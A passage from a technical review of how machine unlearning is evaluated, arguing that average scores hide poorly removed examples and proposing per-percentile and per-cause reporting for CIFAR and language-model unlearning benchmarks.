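| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% | 1.6% |

For SCRUB and gradient ascent, vulnerable images were more exposed when the forget set also contained protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that this happens because each update averages the gradients of a whole batch. If so, averaging causes problems during removal as well as in the score. That could help explain why RUM improved results by grouping images with similar memorization scores. The percentages are rough, since each comes from a single run and 1% of the roughly 200 untrained images is only two.

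Choosing vulnerable images raised the detection rate more than using a stronger attack did. With SCRUB, U-LiRA's detection rate rose from 1.1% to 8.6% when vulnerable images replaced random images of one class. Keeping the random images but switching to RULI raised the rate only to 1.7%. Making both changes raised it to 11.8%.

Collateral damage can also be concentrated in a few examples. After unlearning on CIFAR-10 with each of the four methods, the models still correctly classified 94–98% of the retain set, the training images no one had asked to remove. On the vulnerable images in that set, their accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 96% for the retrained model.

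*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) went further by comparing the distribution of an example's outputs over many unlearned models with the distribution over many retrained ones. Its measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The table gives results for random CIFAR-10 forget sets, with a version of the tug-of-war score (ToW) that uses relative differences.

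| | ToW | Average non-overlap | RULI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.06 | 50% |
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.90 | 92% |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.34 | 70% |
| SalUn with SALA | 0.97 | 0.14 | 52% |

SalUn had the best ToW of the three established methods but by far the worst match to a retrained model on individual images. Although it got about the right number of images correct, its confidence on each image was very different from the retrained model's. Random forget sets can therefore be misleading even when they contain few hard examples.

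SALA, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, gives each example its own target confidence. The target is the confidence expected of models trained with the example if it is to be kept, or without it if it is to be removed. Unlearning stops once enough examples, for instance 95%, are close to their targets. That rule alone could leave 50 of 1,000 examples far from their targets, as in the arithmetic above. SALA reduces this risk by applying the same rule separately to a group of hard examples. The non-overlap scores in the table are still averages, so they don't show the worst image's result.

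### One fact, many questions

Tests of language models also average over the questions used to test each fact. Suppose a test covers 100 facts with ten wordings each, and the unlearned model answers 100 of the 1,000 questions correctly, for an average accuracy of 10%. The model could be answering all ten wordings for ten facts and none for the other 90, or one wording for each of the 100 facts. In the second case, a user who tries enough wordings can recover every fact.

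*Unlearning That Lasts* counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. The test used 15 paraphrases per question on a new set of little-known facts. It also put three unrelated questions and their answers before each paraphrase, which encourages a model to keep answering. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct. After unlearning, measured accuracy on the forget set was up to 43% higher under this rule than when each question was asked once.

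The same change raised the original model's accuracy by 31% before any unlearning, so part of the increase comes from giving a model more chances to answer correctly. If guesses were independent, a model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer to each wording would get at least one of 15 right 54% of the time. A fair test would use the same wordings on a model that never learned the fact. Lucky guesses are also less likely on questions with many possible answers, which the new dataset uses.

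This worst case covers only the wordings. The final score is still the share of facts that came out, so it doesn't show whether those facts mostly belong to one person.

### When an average is good enough

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their ToW scores concealed differences on individual images. They counted how often the unlearned and retrained CIFAR-10 models gave different answers for the same image:

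| | Low memorization | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 3.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| NegGrad | 5.4% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 4.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| SalUn | 6.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Random label | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12.9% |

For most methods, the forget sets with lower ToW scores also had more disagreements with the retrained model, so the average ranked the sets correctly. SalUn was an exception, with both its highest ToW and its highest disagreement rate on the most memorized images. It appeared to succeed there partly because it misclassified about as many images as the retrained model did, though not always the same ones.

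These percentages must include many images outside the forget set. The original model correctly classified all of the most memorized images, but the retrained model got only 23% right, so the two models disagreed on at least 76% of that set, not 7%. The analysis supports using averages to rank forget sets, but it doesn't show how large the errors are on the worst examples.

Averages can also be enough to compare methods. Hayes and colleagues found that the attack needing less compute ranked unlearning methods in a similar order to U-LiRA, and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on that result to justify using simple attacks. In the GPT-2 phone-number test, the seven methods came in the same order on the random, canary and minority sets. But in Llama-2 the order changed, and random labelling was second furthest from zero on the random set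 and closest to zero on the canaries. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that the choice of attack can change the ranking. An average that takes little compute is reasonable for a first comparison, but the SalUn results show that it can rank the wrong method first.

Finding the worst cases takes a lot of computation. U-LiRA required 10,240 unlearned image models, and Hayes and colleagues made 2,400 models to test three small groups of text in PaLM 2. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that, for 1,200 target images, RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one of its comparison models, while U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much.

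Results for small groups are also noisy. If 100 of 1,000 examples still leave a clear trace, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 12%. If two of 20 do, it runs from about 1% to 32%. Random choices during training and unlearning add to the uncertainty. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one image from 100 models that differed only in the order of the batches, and U-LiRA was wrong about ten of them. The example that scores worst in a single run will therefore often do so by chance. It is better to identify the hard examples in some runs and measure them in others.

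If removal requests arrive at random, the average over a random forget set is the right estimate of how much influence remains in total. A developer can use it to decide whether a method is good enough overall, but it doesn't show the person who sent a request how much their own data still influences the model.

### What a removal report should contain

The evidence on the causes of difficulty suggests a format that would be more informative than a single number:

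| What to report | How |
|---|---|
| Choice of forget set | Random, one person's data, or selected for difficulty; how the developer searched for other copies |
| Memorization | Separate results for low, middle and high scores |
| Duplicate count | Separate results for single texts and for several ranges of copies, including near-copies |
| Entanglement | Separate results by similarity to the retain set, with the damage to the most similar retained examples |
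| Time of exposure | Separate results by how long before the end of training the model last trained on the example |
| Spread over examples | Median, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles with confidence intervals, and the share above a stated limit |
| Spread over questions | Average and worst result over a fixed number of wordings |

Each result should come with the same measurement for the retrained model and for the model before unlearning. Without both, a reader can't tell whether unlearning removed an example's influence or the example had little influence to remove.

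An evaluation needs to report more than one percentile, because a single one can miss the worst removals. In the example with 1,000 removals, the median and the 90th percentile are both 1%, and only the 99th percentile shows the 60% trace. Estimating a 99th percentile takes a large forget set or many repeated runs, because the worst 1% of 100 examples is a single example.

Most studies need to break down removal scores by each of the four causes separately, because splitting 1,000 examples into three levels of all four causes at once would create 81 groups of about 12 examples each. Researchers should also define the groups before they see the results, or they could choose the boundaries that make a method look best.

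Some of this information takes little extra work to collect. Measuring average confidence during training, which Zhao and colleagues used as a substitute for memorization, took about 17% of the time needed to retrain the model for CIFAR-10 and 8% for CIFAR-100. Its rank correlation with the true memorization score was −0.80 and −0.91, respectively, where −1 would be a perfect match. A record of the batch order is enough to show when the model saw each example. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* suggests designing benchmarks with difficulty scores calculated before removal.

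Existing benchmarks cover parts of this format. Hubble varies how many times an example is repeated and when the model sees it during training, but not in its removal tests. DUAL covers prominence and training stage. The NeurIPS competition has a separate $\varepsilon$ for each example, which is enough to calculate percentiles.

*Unlearning That Lasts* reviews five widely used language-model benchmarks. TOFU and WHP (about Harry Potter) use questions and answers, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about harmful topics. MUSE adds word-for-word completion and membership inference attacks, while RWKU also checks abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness. The review mentions no percentiles or breakdown by any of the four causes, but it is brief, so the benchmarks may still report them. The choice of examples matters on TOFU, where circuit scores were used to choose an easy set and a hard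 set, and the usual forget set was much closer in difficulty to the easy one.
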